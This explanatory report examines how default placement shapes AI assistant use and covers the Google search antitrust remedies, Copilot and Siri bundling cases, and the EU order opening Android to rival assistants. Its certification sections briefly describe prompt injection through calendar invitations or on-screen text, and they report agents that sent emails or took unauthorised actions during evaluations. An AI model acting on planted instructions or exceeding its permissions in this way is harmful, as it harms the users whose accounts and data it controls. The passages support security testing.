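Website visits are an even worse measure for this purpose, because they leave out requests made through an app or a button on the phone. Counts of prompts are better if they include those requests. In June 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share* (Ubergizmo, 2026), which cites the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) both reported that ChatGPT no longer had most of the market. But "market share" can refer to people, visits or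 time, and a preinstalled assistant could have a large share of one and a small share of another.

Paying for an assistant is the clearest sign of a deliberate choice, because keeping a free default takes no decision. By this measure ChatGPT does twice as well as Gemini. But most users don't pay, and defaults are most likely to influence those who care too little to pay. Copilot's 8 per cent may also overstate people's preference for it, because Microsoft added Copilot to its household subscriptions and some subscribers may really be paying for Word and Excel.

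### Gemini's rise and Copilot's place in Windows

Gemini had 90 million monthly users in October 2024 and 350 million in March 2025, according to court documents cited in 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025). During those months, Samsung began selling the Galaxy S25, whose power button opens Gemini. But Google was also improving the product. In September 2025 it credited one new feature, the image generator Nano Banana, with attracting 23 million new users, about a tenth of what the app gained between May and the third quarter of that year.

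In the United States, Gemini's share of prompts to seven assistants rose from 17 per cent in January 2026 to 30 per cent in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 per cent. Rijo takes these figures from the research firm Comscore, and they come without a panel size or margin of error. Gemini's share rose before the forced switch from Google Assistant, although many newer phones already opened Gemini. Gemini gained 13 of the 20 points that ChatGPT lost, and the other five assistants, including Claude, gained the remaining seven.

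Comparing iPhone and Android owners gives a better idea of what the default does. PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers payments, surveyed 2,663 US consumers in April 2026 and reported the results in *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*. Among those who named the AI platforms they had used in the past year, 83 per cent of iPhone owners and 65 per cent of Android owners had used ChatGPT. Gemini came second, and did better on Android, where it is the default. But Copilot, which is the default on neither phone, was also more popular among Android owners (40 per cent) than iPhone owners (33 per cent). The two groups probably differ in other ways, such as income or the kind of computer they own, which may explain part of ChatGPT's 18-point gap.

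Microsoft has put Copilot on the Windows taskbar and given it its own key on new keyboards. Yet fewer than 4.5 per cent of Microsoft 365's business customers pay for Copilot, and far fewer return to it every week, according to *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026). *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Microsoft was again aiming its most capable AI at businesses. It was also merging a collection of Copilot products that critics said had confused customers.

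Gemini may have done better than Copilot because it was replacing Google Assistant, which Android owners had used for years. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* predicted that Gemini's use would rise as it took Assistant's place, without anyone having to change their behaviour. Copilot had no such habit to build on in Windows, and people who have a browser open can reach ChatGPT about as easily as Copilot. The old Siri was also established on iPhones but did poorly, which PYMNTS attributed to abilities that lagged behind what people expected.

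### Other reasons for choosing an assistant

Quality doesn't explain the size of ChatGPT's lead, at least among the technology enthusiasts surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026). The survey asked people to rate each assistant they used and drew 388 responses in late 2025, largely from technology forums on Reddit. ChatGPT had more than twice as many users as Claude or DeepSeek, but satisfaction with the three was too similar to rank them. In PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without*, users named ChatGPT the most helpful assistant for every kind of personal task, with 37 to 44 per cent choosing it, depending on the task. That may be because ChatGPT is better, but it also has more users who could name it.

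Brand also affects which assistants people use. In Zou's survey, 60 per cent of people who knew of Gemini but didn't use it ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most. The equivalent figure for ChatGPT was 54 per cent. Google's name would therefore help Gemini even if people had to download it. But trust alone doesn't determine use. Among people who ranked both, 59 per cent put Claude above ChatGPT, yet Claude has far fewer users.

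Habit is harder to separate from the effect of a default. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. Familiarity may explain some of the gap, but people who began with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left, which would raise the average among those who stayed. Habit also doesn't keep everyone from switching. Of the 21 people who had made Gemini their main assistant after using another, 18 came from ChatGPT.

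If habit accounts for much of ChatGPT's lead, that lead is weaker evidence against the power of defaults than it seems. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, before its main rivals, and became the option many people already had. A phone maker that preinstalls an assistant today may be too late to form the habit in people who already use one, but it could still do so in people who have never used AI.

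Employers also choose assistants for people. Among workers who use AI in their jobs, 73 per cent use ChatGPT, 55 per cent Gemini and 47 per cent Copilot, so Copilot trails even at work, where Microsoft's sales to employers should help it most. PYMNTS estimates that using an assistant at work raises personal use by 10 percentage points for Copilot, 9 for Gemini and Claude, and 4 for ChatGPT. It attributes Copilot's gain to distribution rather than preference, but Claude's gain is almost as large, and Claude doesn't come with Windows or Office. People may also use the same assistant in both places because they like it.

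Among people who use Copilot at work, fewer than half of Mac users also use it at home, compared with 79 per cent of baby boomers and older people. This suggests that preinstallation increases use, since Macs don't come with Copilot, but people who buy Macs may also care less for Microsoft's products.

### Using several assistants

Most people in the Bing experiment used one search engine for nearly everything, so a default could capture almost all of a person's searches. By contrast, 82 per cent of respondents in the survey by Awan and colleagues had used at least two AI assistants in the past six months, and 53 per cent had used at least three. Zou found that about four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only 43 per cent mainly used different assistants for different kinds of task. The 43 per cent matters more here, because trying a rival once does little to reduce a person's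 use of the default.

These people may use the default assistant for some tasks and not others. Claude is the main assistant for 33 per cent of coding users, though its overall share is 7 per cent. Someone might ask Gemini for directions and use ChatGPT to check a contract. Using both also weakens two of the mechanisms that keep people with a default search engine, because people who open ChatGPT every day remember that Gemini has a rival and know what that rival is like.

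The other 57 per cent may behave more like search users. Among people who mainly use Gemini, 38 per cent divide their tasks between assistants, the lowest share of any group, compared with 51 per cent of those who mainly use Claude. Zou suggests that Gemini serves them as a "settled default", but they may have simpler needs. Even people who choose an assistant carefully can overlook its settings. More than 80 per cent of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet roughly 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant's developer trains models on those conversations.

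Assistants that do more than answer questions could be harder to leave than a search engine. Zou points out that switching gets harder as conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files build up. This favors whichever assistant a person already uses most, which for most American users is ChatGPT, so it doesn't necessarily help the default. People who mainly use Gemini don't yet seem to find switching hard. They rated its difficulty at 2.9 out of 5, the lowest rating of any group.

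The default assistant benefits more clearly from its access to the device. Any assistant can suggest a tour for six people, but to find and book one from a photo on the screen, it must see the screen and work in the Expedia app. The operating system's owner decides which assistants may do that, and Google reserves some of these functions for Gemini. A rival could therefore be less useful on an Android phone even if its model were better, and people who thought about the choice could still have good reason to stay with Gemini. But some tasks don't need such access. Herrera reports early success for Meta's Muse, an app in which people create an agent to handle food orders and bank statements.

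### How to test an assistant's default position

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing what the power button opens. Researchers would recruit Android owners and randomly assign them Gemini, ChatGPT or a list to choose from. Android already has a setting for this, so the researchers wouldn't need Google's help. They would record requests to every assistant for six months, by kind of task, and ask half of each group to choose again after three months.

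If people with ChatGPT on the button used it for most tasks and kept it when asked to choose again, the default would have changed what they prefer. If many went back to Gemini only when asked, inattention would better explain why they had stayed with ChatGPT. If the button changed only which assistant handled alarms and directions, while people kept opening their usual app for everything else, preinstallation would matter much less than in search. To separate the effect of the button from that of the functions reserved for Gemini, another group would need a rival assistant with the same access to the screen and other apps, which would require Google's cooperation.

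The researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 30 per cent in the share who mainly use Gemini.

Companies sometimes make changes that come close to such an experiment. According to Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026), Microsoft merged its two Copilot apps in August and September 2026 and updated almost everyone automatically, but phone users had to download a new app. If Copilot then lost a much larger share of its users on phones than on computers, many phone users had probably kept using it only because it was already installed. The comparison is imperfect because the change reached phones about a month before computers, and Microsoft announced its redesigned Copilot on 25 September.

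Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from iPhones in the EU allows a longer comparison. Researchers could track ChatGPT use on iPhones inside and outside the EU before and after the launch, much as the Firefox study did for browsers. If ChatGPT use fell only where Siri AI was available, the drop would reflect both a better Siri and its default position, and researchers would still need an experiment to separate the two effects.

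## Court cases on paid defaults and bundling

US judge Amit Mehta had to decide how much a default matters without an experiment of this kind, so he relied on contracts, internal documents and executives' testimony. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in web search by paying other companies to make its search engine the default (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024). His 2025 remedies cover AI assistants as well as search engines. Google can still pay to make Gemini the default assistant, but Mehta limited the length of the contracts and the conditions Google can attach.

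### What Google paid for

Google gave browser companies, phone makers and mobile carriers a share of the advertising revenue from searches on their products. By 2021 these payments cost Google $26.3 billion a year, almost four times the rest of its spending on search, according to the Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which sets out the trial court's findings. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022.

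Google first licensed its search engine to Apple without asking for exclusivity. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it, Google began paying Apple a share of revenue to be the exclusive default in Safari. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 for the freedom to choose other defaults and still receive a share, but Google insisted on exclusivity.

Google licensed the Play Store to Android phone makers for free, but only if they also took Google Search and Chrome and put Google's search box on the home screen. They could add competing browsers and search boxes, but only Samsung did, because phone makers generally think two apps for the same job make a phone worse. Google also offered Samsung, Motorola and the carriers Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile a share of revenue if they agreed not to preinstall or promote a competing search service.

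A phone maker could have taken the free apps, refused the money and promoted Bing. None did, and Mehta concluded that no rational company would give up so much revenue.

### From user inertia to the exclusion of rivals

US law allows a company to have a monopoly that it won with a better product. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on monopolies, forbids the company to keep that monopoly by shutting out competitors. The Justice Department and the states therefore had to prove that Google had monopoly power and that its contracts excluded competitors.

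Google handled nearly 90 per cent of US searches in 2020, and nearly 95 per cent of those on mobile devices. An internal Google study found that the company could lower the quality of its search engine without losing revenue, and Google admitted that it changed the product without worrying that users might leave, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Client Alert*. Mehta took this as evidence of monopoly power, since a company with strong competitors would expect to lose customers if its product got worse.

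The study also matters for safety, because companies have less commercial reason to fix faults when few customers leave over them. A default assistant could give poor medical advice for a long time with little effect on its owner's revenue. Worse results also drove few people away in the Bing experiment. Neither finding is direct evidence about dangerous errors, since a less relevant web page is easy to overlook, while a widely reported injury could bring lawsuits and drive users away. Assistants also face more competition than Google's search engine did.

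Mehta began his case against Google's contracts with the finding that the preset option is by far the most efficient way to reach people, because they rarely change their search engine. About half of all US searches went through defaults that the contracts covered. Another 20 per cent came from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default.

More searches also mean more data. A search engine records which results people click on and how soon they return to the list, and uses this to improve its rankings. Google received nine times as many searches as all its competitors combined. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data, which Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. The gap was especially wide for unusual searches. *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025) cites an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases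 that people typed into Google or Bing during one week, which found that 93 per cent were typed only into Google.

Better results attracted more users and more advertising money, part of which Google spent on the next default contracts. Its competitors had trouble getting started. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, could answer 60 per cent of queries from its own index of the web, but it shut down within four years, partly because it could not get efficient distribution. Investors regarded search as a "no fly zone". Apple could have built its own search engine, but Google's payments gave it a good reason not to. Without serious competition, Google was able to raise the price of text advertisements, often by 5 to 15 per cent at a time.

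Google replies that it won the contracts by being better. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that the company told the appeals court Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most money. Mehta agreed that Google has the best search engine. But the government had to show only that the contracts excluded competitors and seemed reasonably capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly, not that Google would have lost its monopoly without them. Google then failed to show that the contracts had to be exclusive to produce the benefits it claimed.

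Under that legal standard, a contract can help to protect a monopoly that might have survived without it. This helps to reconcile the ruling with the finding by Allcott and colleagues that most people would choose Google anyway. It also means that, despite the ruling against Google, ending the contracts may not change which search engine people use.

### What the court ordered in 2025

Mehta decided on the remedies in September 2025 and settled their wording on 5 December. They last six years and apply to phones, tablets, laptops and desktop computers in the United States, except those running Google's ChromeOS. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* lists the terms that Google can no longer use in contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app:

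- Google may not license the Play Store or any other app on condition that the partner installs or features one of these four products.
- It may not make payment for placing one Google app depend on the placement of another.
- It may not make payment depend on the partner keeping any of the four products for more than a year.
- It may not stop a partner from offering another search engine, browser or AI product at the same time.

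In September Mehta had also announced a general ban on exclusive contracts for these products. He left it out of the final judgment because an injunction has to specify what it forbids, and relied on the particular prohibitions instead.

Mehta made several of those prohibitions stricter in December, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains. Google wanted the rules to cover only conditions that appear in an agreement. Mehta instead wrote that Google "shall not condition", so that it cannot get the same result by refusing to license the Play Store to a company that won't install Search. Google also proposed contracts of several years that partners could leave annually, but Mehta required default contracts to end after one year because partners had previously renewed them without seriously considering anyone else.

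The rules for Apple are now as strict as those for Android phone makers. Google must allow a separate choice for each device and for each place where a search engine or assistant can appear, such as Safari or Siri.

| What Google might do | Result under the judgment |
|---|---|
| Pay Samsung for one year to have the power button open Gemini | Allowed |
| Pay Samsung for three years under a single default contract | Barred |
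| License Google Maps only to phone makers that install Gemini | Barred |
| Pay Apple for a Gemini default on iPhones only if Macs have it too | Barred |
| Forbid Motorola to preinstall ChatGPT alongside Gemini | Barred |
| Make Gemini the default on Google's own Pixel phones | Not barred |

The last row follows from Mehta's refusal to add a rule against Google favouring its own products. For the same reason, the judgment doesn't obviously prevent Google from replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on phones people already own.

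Google must also share some of the data that its contracts helped it collect. Each qualified competitor can get one copy of some information about Google's index, including the addresses of web pages, when Google last visited them and how likely they are to be spam. Competitors still have to collect and process the pages themselves. They can also get some records of what people searched for and how they used the results. Mehta refused to include Google's database of facts, the Knowledge Graph, or data about advertisements.

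Google must supply competitors with search results and text advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own technology. To qualify for any of this help, a company must meet data-security standards, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to compete in search. It must requalify each year. A Technical Committee helps the Justice Department and the states apply these rules. Competitors may not normally sell or share the data but can ask the committee for an exception, according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge largely sides with DOJ in finalizing remedy* (2025).

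Mehta refused the government's most drastic requests. He would not order Google to sell Chrome, because breaking up a company requires stronger proof that its illegal conduct caused the monopoly. Google's lawful work on its search engine had also contributed to the monopoly, and Chrome depends so heavily on Google's systems that a sale would probably damage it. He rejected a possible later sale of Android for similar reasons. He declined to require choice screens because courts should avoid dictating product design and nobody had shown that such screens increase competition between search engines. He also refused to ban payments for default placement, and that refusal is now the main dispute over the remedies.

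### Why a search case covers Gemini

No witness at the 2023 trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. At the 2025 hearing on remedies, the first witness made them a central issue. People were already asking chatbots questions they used to type into Google, and Google was putting AI answers into its search results.

Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice-president, testified in April 2025 that Google had also been paying Samsung since January to preinstall the Gemini assistant on its phones. Samsung received a fixed monthly amount for each device and a share of Gemini's advertising revenue, under a contract lasting at least two years. The figures are confidential, but a Justice Department lawyer called the sum enormous.

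Google's contract with Samsung looked like the start of the strategy Google had used for search, but its competitors had agreements too. Motorola had agreed to preinstall the AI search app Perplexity and to work with Microsoft on Copilot, although Perplexity would not appear on the home screen or respond to a spoken command. OpenAI had agreements with Apple, T-Mobile and others. Mehta saw the Samsung contract as a sign that the 2024 ruling was already affecting how Google dealt with its partners.

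Google objected that it had no monopoly in AI. In December 2024 OpenAI put its own share of the US market at about 85 per cent and Gemini's at 7 per cent. Google therefore wanted looser rules for Gemini and argued that it should be allowed to offer YouTube and Google Maps only to companies that agreed to distribute its AI products exclusively.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this. A remedy can cover a new product if the company could use its old tactics with that product to protect its monopoly, and Mehta thought Google could do this with Gemini. But he accepted a narrower definition of AI products than the government proposed. The rules apply only to products for which answering questions on a wide range of subjects is a main function, so they don't cover AI features for sorting photographs or writing email. They also exclude watches and cars, where Gemini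 is replacing Google Assistant too.

Apple and Google announced their multi-year Siri AI agreement five weeks after Mehta limited default contracts to one year. His limit covers agreements that make a Google product the default, so it might apply if Siri AI counts as a Google AI product inside Siri rather than as Apple's own product.

### Whether annual contracts help if Google can always pay more

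According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025), annual renegotiation is meant to give competitors, especially AI companies, a chance at important placements. Competitors will know when each contract ends and can prepare an offer, but this only helps those able to make a winning one.

Suppose a phone maker has 1 million customers, of whom 600,000 will use whichever search engine is the default. Google earns $10 a year from each user of its search engine, while a competitor with fewer advertisers earns $6. The default is then worth $6 million a year to Google and $3.6 million to the competitor. Google can outbid the competitor and still make a profit, whether the contract lasts one year or five. With more frequent bidding, Google might pay more but still win.

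Data sharing should help if it improves the competitor's product enough that the competitor earns more from each user. A payment ban would work more directly, because the phone maker would then choose between a payment from the competitor and no payment from Google.

Mehta accepted this logic but feared that many companies would keep Google anyway, because it is the best search engine and their customers expect it. Google would then save tens of billions of dollars a year and still get the searches. Companies that switched would probably earn less, since some users would go back to Google and the remaining bidders would have less reason to offer a high price. Mehta thought the lost income could harm small browsers, raise phone prices and leave Apple with less money for new products. He was not certain any of this would happen, but considered the risk too great.

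He also admitted that continued payments could weaken his other remedies. He accepted that risk because AI companies were attracting hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, which made them better able to compete with Google than search companies had been for decades. He is prepared to reconsider banning the payments if competition does not recover.

The Justice Department argues on appeal that Mehta asked the questions in the wrong order. It says that under a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company DuPont, a court must first determine what will restore competition, and can consider harm to other businesses only when choosing between remedies that would work. Mehta never decided whether his remedies could work without a payment ban. The states add that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in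 Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) also supports a ban.

For search, the government has the stronger argument about annual contracts. Apple's Eddy Cue told the court that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers, and no competitor comes close to Google's search revenue. For assistants, the outcome is harder to predict, because ChatGPT is more popular than Gemini and OpenAI can raise a lot of money. But Google can use its search profits to pay for Gemini's placement, and the Justice Department fears that it will do so before competitors have time to establish themselves.

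Annual contracts could have a safety benefit that Mehta did not discuss. A phone maker that discovers a serious flaw in its default assistant will be able to switch to another within a year. But the phone maker may have little reason to look for flaws if the supplier of the worse model offers more money.

### The state of the appeals

Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked for the ruling to be suspended in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit is considering both appeals.

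Google wants the court to overturn the 2024 ruling. It argues that a contract cannot be exclusive if it lets the partner deal with competitors, and that Mehta defined the search market too narrowly. It also challenges the orders to share data and supply search results, including their extension to AI companies. The government defends the ruling and the orders, and asks for the payment ban.

Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeals court had not scheduled one when the Justice Department filed its final brief on 21 October. Google and the government are still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies. Google says some of the government's proposals go beyond what Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

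If Google gets the 2024 ruling overturned, the restrictions on its Gemini contracts would probably end too, because Mehta imposed them as a remedy for the search monopoly. He did not find that Google had done anything illegal with Gemini.

### Bundling cases against Microsoft and Apple

Mehta took many of his legal tests from an earlier case about a default. In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, which had built its browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows and prevented computer makers from removing it. The government said Microsoft did this to stop Netscape, a competing browser, from threatening Windows.

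In 2001 the appeals court that now has the Google case ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. People could still download Netscape, but Microsoft had closed off Netscape's most efficient ways of reaching users. The court overturned an order to split Microsoft in two and told the trial court to reconsider whether bundling the browser with Windows was illegal tying, weighing the benefits of integration against the harm to competition. The government then dropped the tying claim, and the main dispute ended in a settlement that restricted Microsoft's contracts and made it share technical information. The case therefore left open when adding a program to an operating system becomes illegal, which is also the difficult question about Copilot in Windows.

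Australia's case over Copilot uses consumer law instead. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over how it added Copilot to Microsoft 365. Microsoft had told about 2.7 million Australian subscribers that their price would rise. According to the regulator, Microsoft's messages implied that customers had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but customers learned about it only if they began to cancel.

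Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to customers who moved to the Classic plan. The Federal Court of Australia had not decided the case by the end of that year. A ruling against Microsoft would establish that it misled customers about their options, but Microsoft could still bundle Copilot with Word and Excel if it described the alternatives properly.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025. xAI objected to Apple building ChatGPT, and no other chatbot, into the iPhone's AI features. It said this gave OpenAI user requests that competitors could not get, much like the data Google gained from its search defaults. It also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store. Apple and OpenAI denied that their agreement was exclusive.

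The judge refused to dismiss the case in autumn 2025, which meant only that xAI could try to prove its claims. By the end of the year, the court had not ruled on whether Apple or OpenAI had broken the law. The comparison with Google has weaknesses, because Google paid for its defaults when it already had nearly 90 per cent of searches, while Siri passed requests to ChatGPT only in certain cases and people could still download Grok. Apple's later agreement with Google also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI had shut other AI developers out of the iPhone.

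### Safety and accuracy in these rulings

None of the remedies Mehta listed in September 2025 makes placement depend on a product's safety or accuracy. The placement rules he explained in December concern payments, conditions and contract length. His security standards apply to companies that receive Google's data, and protect the people whose searches are in that data. A company that failed those standards would lose access to the data but could still pay a phone maker to install its assistant.

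Safety came up mainly in arguments for leaving Google's business as it was. Google said its contracts helped keep devices secure, but Mehta found that security did not require exclusivity. He gave security more weight when he refused to order the sale of Chrome, because the browser depends on Google for cybersecurity functions, including protection against dangerous websites.

The data-sharing order could make some assistants more accurate. A model that looks up web pages before answering can give more recent and reliable information, though it will still make mistakes. Access to part of Google's index should help competitors build such a system, but they don't have to show that their answers have improved.

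The Microsoft settlement set no standard for the quality of a bundled program, and the Australian case is about what Microsoft told its customers. Mehta would have struggled to set a quality standard for Google's products, because a remedy in a monopoly case has to address the violation. He rejected a proposal to give website publishers more control over how Google uses their content because it had nothing to do with the illegal contracts. A safety test for Gemini would have faced the same objection, since the government had not accused Google of distributing an unsafe product.

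## Opening phones and messaging apps to rival assistants

Mehta's remedies restrict what Google can put in its contracts, whereas the European Commission's order of 16 July 2026 covers Android itself. Google must let rival assistants use the same Android functions as Gemini. Unlike the US remedies, the order lets Google require a rival to pass a security check before using the most sensitive of those functions.

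### Installed but unable to act

Anyone with an Android phone can download ChatGPT and ask it questions, but they can't wake it hands-free by saying its name. Phones that respond to "Hey Google" have a low-power chip that listens for those words all the time. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) explains that Google has not let other developers program the chip to recognize their own wake words.

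The default assistant is the one that opens when the user holds a button. An assistant's *privileged system access* determines what it can do once open, such as reading the screen or working in other apps.

On Android, an assistant's access to the phone's functions depends partly on whether it is the default. Only the default assistant can use AppSearch, a store on the phone that holds data from many apps. A user who wants a rival to search this data has to make it the default in place of Gemini. Google reserves other functions for its own services, whichever assistant the user chooses as the default. One of these is Computer Control, which lets an assistant operate other apps in the background.

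### What Google has to open

The order is based on Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, which requires a *gatekeeper* (a large platform company that the Commission has designated under the Act) to give other companies free and effective *interoperability* with its operating system. In practice, other companies' software must be able to use the same device functions as the gatekeeper's own services.

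In January 2026, the Commission opened a "specification" procedure to spell out what Google must do under this rule, without accusing it of a breach. It published draft measures in April. The July decision is binding, but this procedure can't lead to a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission would have to open a separate investigation to fine Google for ignoring the decision.

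The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* divides the 11 features into four groups. Google may require certification for five of them.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press of the home button or navigation handle | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to its own name with the screen off | No |
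| Context | Central access to app data on the phone | Search data that apps and the user have agreed to share | Possible |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions without a request, such as a flight number during a call | Possible |
| Context | Ambient data | Use the live microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration with apps | Carry out tasks that an app's developer offers, such as sending a message | Possible |
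| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app as a person would, in a hidden window | Possible |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Possible |
| Resources | Android's own on-device models | Use models such as Gemini Nano on equal terms with Google | No |
| Resources | Other on-device models | Install and run its own model on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

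An assistant can complete the same task through structured integration or screen automation. With structured integration, a food-delivery app might offer a "reorder" function, and the assistant can use only the functions the developer provides. With screen automation, the assistant opens the app, reads the menu, selects a dish and fills in the address. This lets it work with many more apps, but a mistake or a hidden instruction on the screen can also lead it to act in more of them.

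Google must include these measures in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, so that a user could call on one for directions and another for messages. The April draft had set most deadlines at 1 January 2027. Whenever Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must make it available to rivals at the same time as to its own services.

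Google must give rivals free access that works as well as its own, without extra menus or warnings designed to discourage users. It can't make access depend on the rival being the default assistant. The order covers Android phones from every manufacturer. Manufacturers don't have to add chips they would otherwise leave out, and Google can't pass the work on to them.

Phone makers can still preinstall apps, choose the default and charge for the position. Samsung, for example, can still accept payment from Google to make the power button open Gemini. The invocation measure concerns the home button and the navigation handle, the bar at the bottom of the screen that replaced the home button on many phones.

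Equal access will mainly help rivals win over people who already think about which assistant to use. Suppose a third of phone owners never reconsider which assistant they use, roughly the proportion that Allcott and colleagues estimated for search engines on computers. If better access raised the share of owners who would prefer a certain rival from 20 to 40 per cent, the share who used it would rise from about 13 to 27 per cent. Another 13 per cent would prefer the rival but stay with the default, Gemini.

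### How certification works

An assistant that can read a person's messages and send replies can do a lot of damage if somebody hijacks it. Google may therefore limit five features to assistants that meet conditions on privacy, security and integrity (the proper working of the phone's system). These conditions must be objective and apply equally to everyone, and Google may not add commercial ones.

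Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027, so that the Commission and other companies can comment, and final conditions by 1 May. From that day, developers can apply to Google or to an independent certifier, and must receive a decision within four weeks.

The decision sketches what the conditions may cover, and Alba Ribera Martínez, a specialist in competition law, describes them in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). A developer may have to show that its assistant can reason well enough to act on what a user wants, and that it has "adequately hardened" the assistant against the main risks of AI agents. It may also have to show that it keeps up with newly discovered weaknesses and has procedures for monitoring the assistant's resilience. Monitoring matters because developers change their models often, and a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next.

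After certification, Google can still revoke an assistant's certificate, or temporarily suspend the assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. Google also approves the independent certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals.

Users can opt out of the certification requirement for a particular service on their own phone, and Google's services must meet the same conditions as everyone else's (Bologa, 2026, *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*).

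### Whom the test binds

The test will affect developers of rival assistants most. Without a certificate, their products can detect a wake word and read the screen but can't work in other apps unless the user opts out. A developer that loses its certificate loses that ability for nearly all its Android users in the EU at once.

The rule of equal conditions may do more to protect rivals than to make Google improve Gemini. Suppose Google wanted to require that an assistant resist 99 per cent of attacks in a standard test, and Gemini resisted 95 per cent. Google would have to improve Gemini, withdraw Gemini's access to the five features or, most easily, lower the requirement to 95 per cent. The rule stops Google from holding rivals to a standard that Gemini fails, but it doesn't require a standard higher than the one Gemini already meets.

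Google also has a conflict of interest in judging its own assistant. An independent certifier would be a better judge, but it would depend on Google's approval to stay in business. And Google has little reason to suspend Gemini, even though a fault in Gemini would affect many more people than a fault in a small rival's assistant.

The regime also depends on Google choosing to set conditions, which the decision allows but does not require. Google will almost certainly set them, given how strongly it has argued for vetting. But because the conditions are optional, the test is a limited exception to a duty to share, and the Commission did not design it as a general safety standard for assistants.

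Phone makers don't need a certificate for the assistant they make the default, so they could sell the position to one that has never applied, as long as it can work without the five features. The conditions that Ribera Martínez quotes also don't set a standard for the accuracy of answers. An assistant could resist every attempt to hijack it and still give dangerous advice about medicines. The Commission didn't have to decide whether every default assistant should have to pass a test.

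Much will depend on how the certifiers test. Bologa proposes asking an assistant to rearrange a meeting and then making three things go wrong: an invitation contains malicious instructions, something tries to send data to a service the user hasn't approved, and, halfway through, the user withdraws permission to read the calendar. The independent certifiers and the Commission would see the detailed results, and Google's assistant would take the same tests. The results would be much easier to check than a developer's general promise that it has hardened its product.

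Some evidence suggests that such tests are worthwhile. Bologa cites a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from their account after an instruction that said only "continue". The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cyber-security evaluation, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. But the institute had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so we can't infer from its count how often an ordinary phone assistant would take such actions.

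### The case for equal access

Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, wrote in favour of the April draft. She argues that most people carry one phone, so developers must go through its operating system to reach them. A company that owns the operating system and also makes an assistant can win users by giving rivals worse access, even when the rivals have better models.

She fears that the usage data gained from this advantage would then widen it, as she thinks happened in search, until rivals could no longer catch up. She expects court rulings to come too late, because US and European authorities spent more than a decade on Google's conduct in search with little success. She concludes that regulators should open phones to rival assistants before one company dominates the market.

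The argument is more convincing for tasks than for conversation. ChatGPT became the most popular assistant in the United States without Gemini's access to Android, so people evidently value an assistant that only answers questions. Scott Morton, however, finds it hard to see how an assistant that can't act in other apps would appeal to anyone. If people also come to expect an assistant to book taxis and move appointments, ChatGPT's lead could shrink for reasons unrelated to its model.

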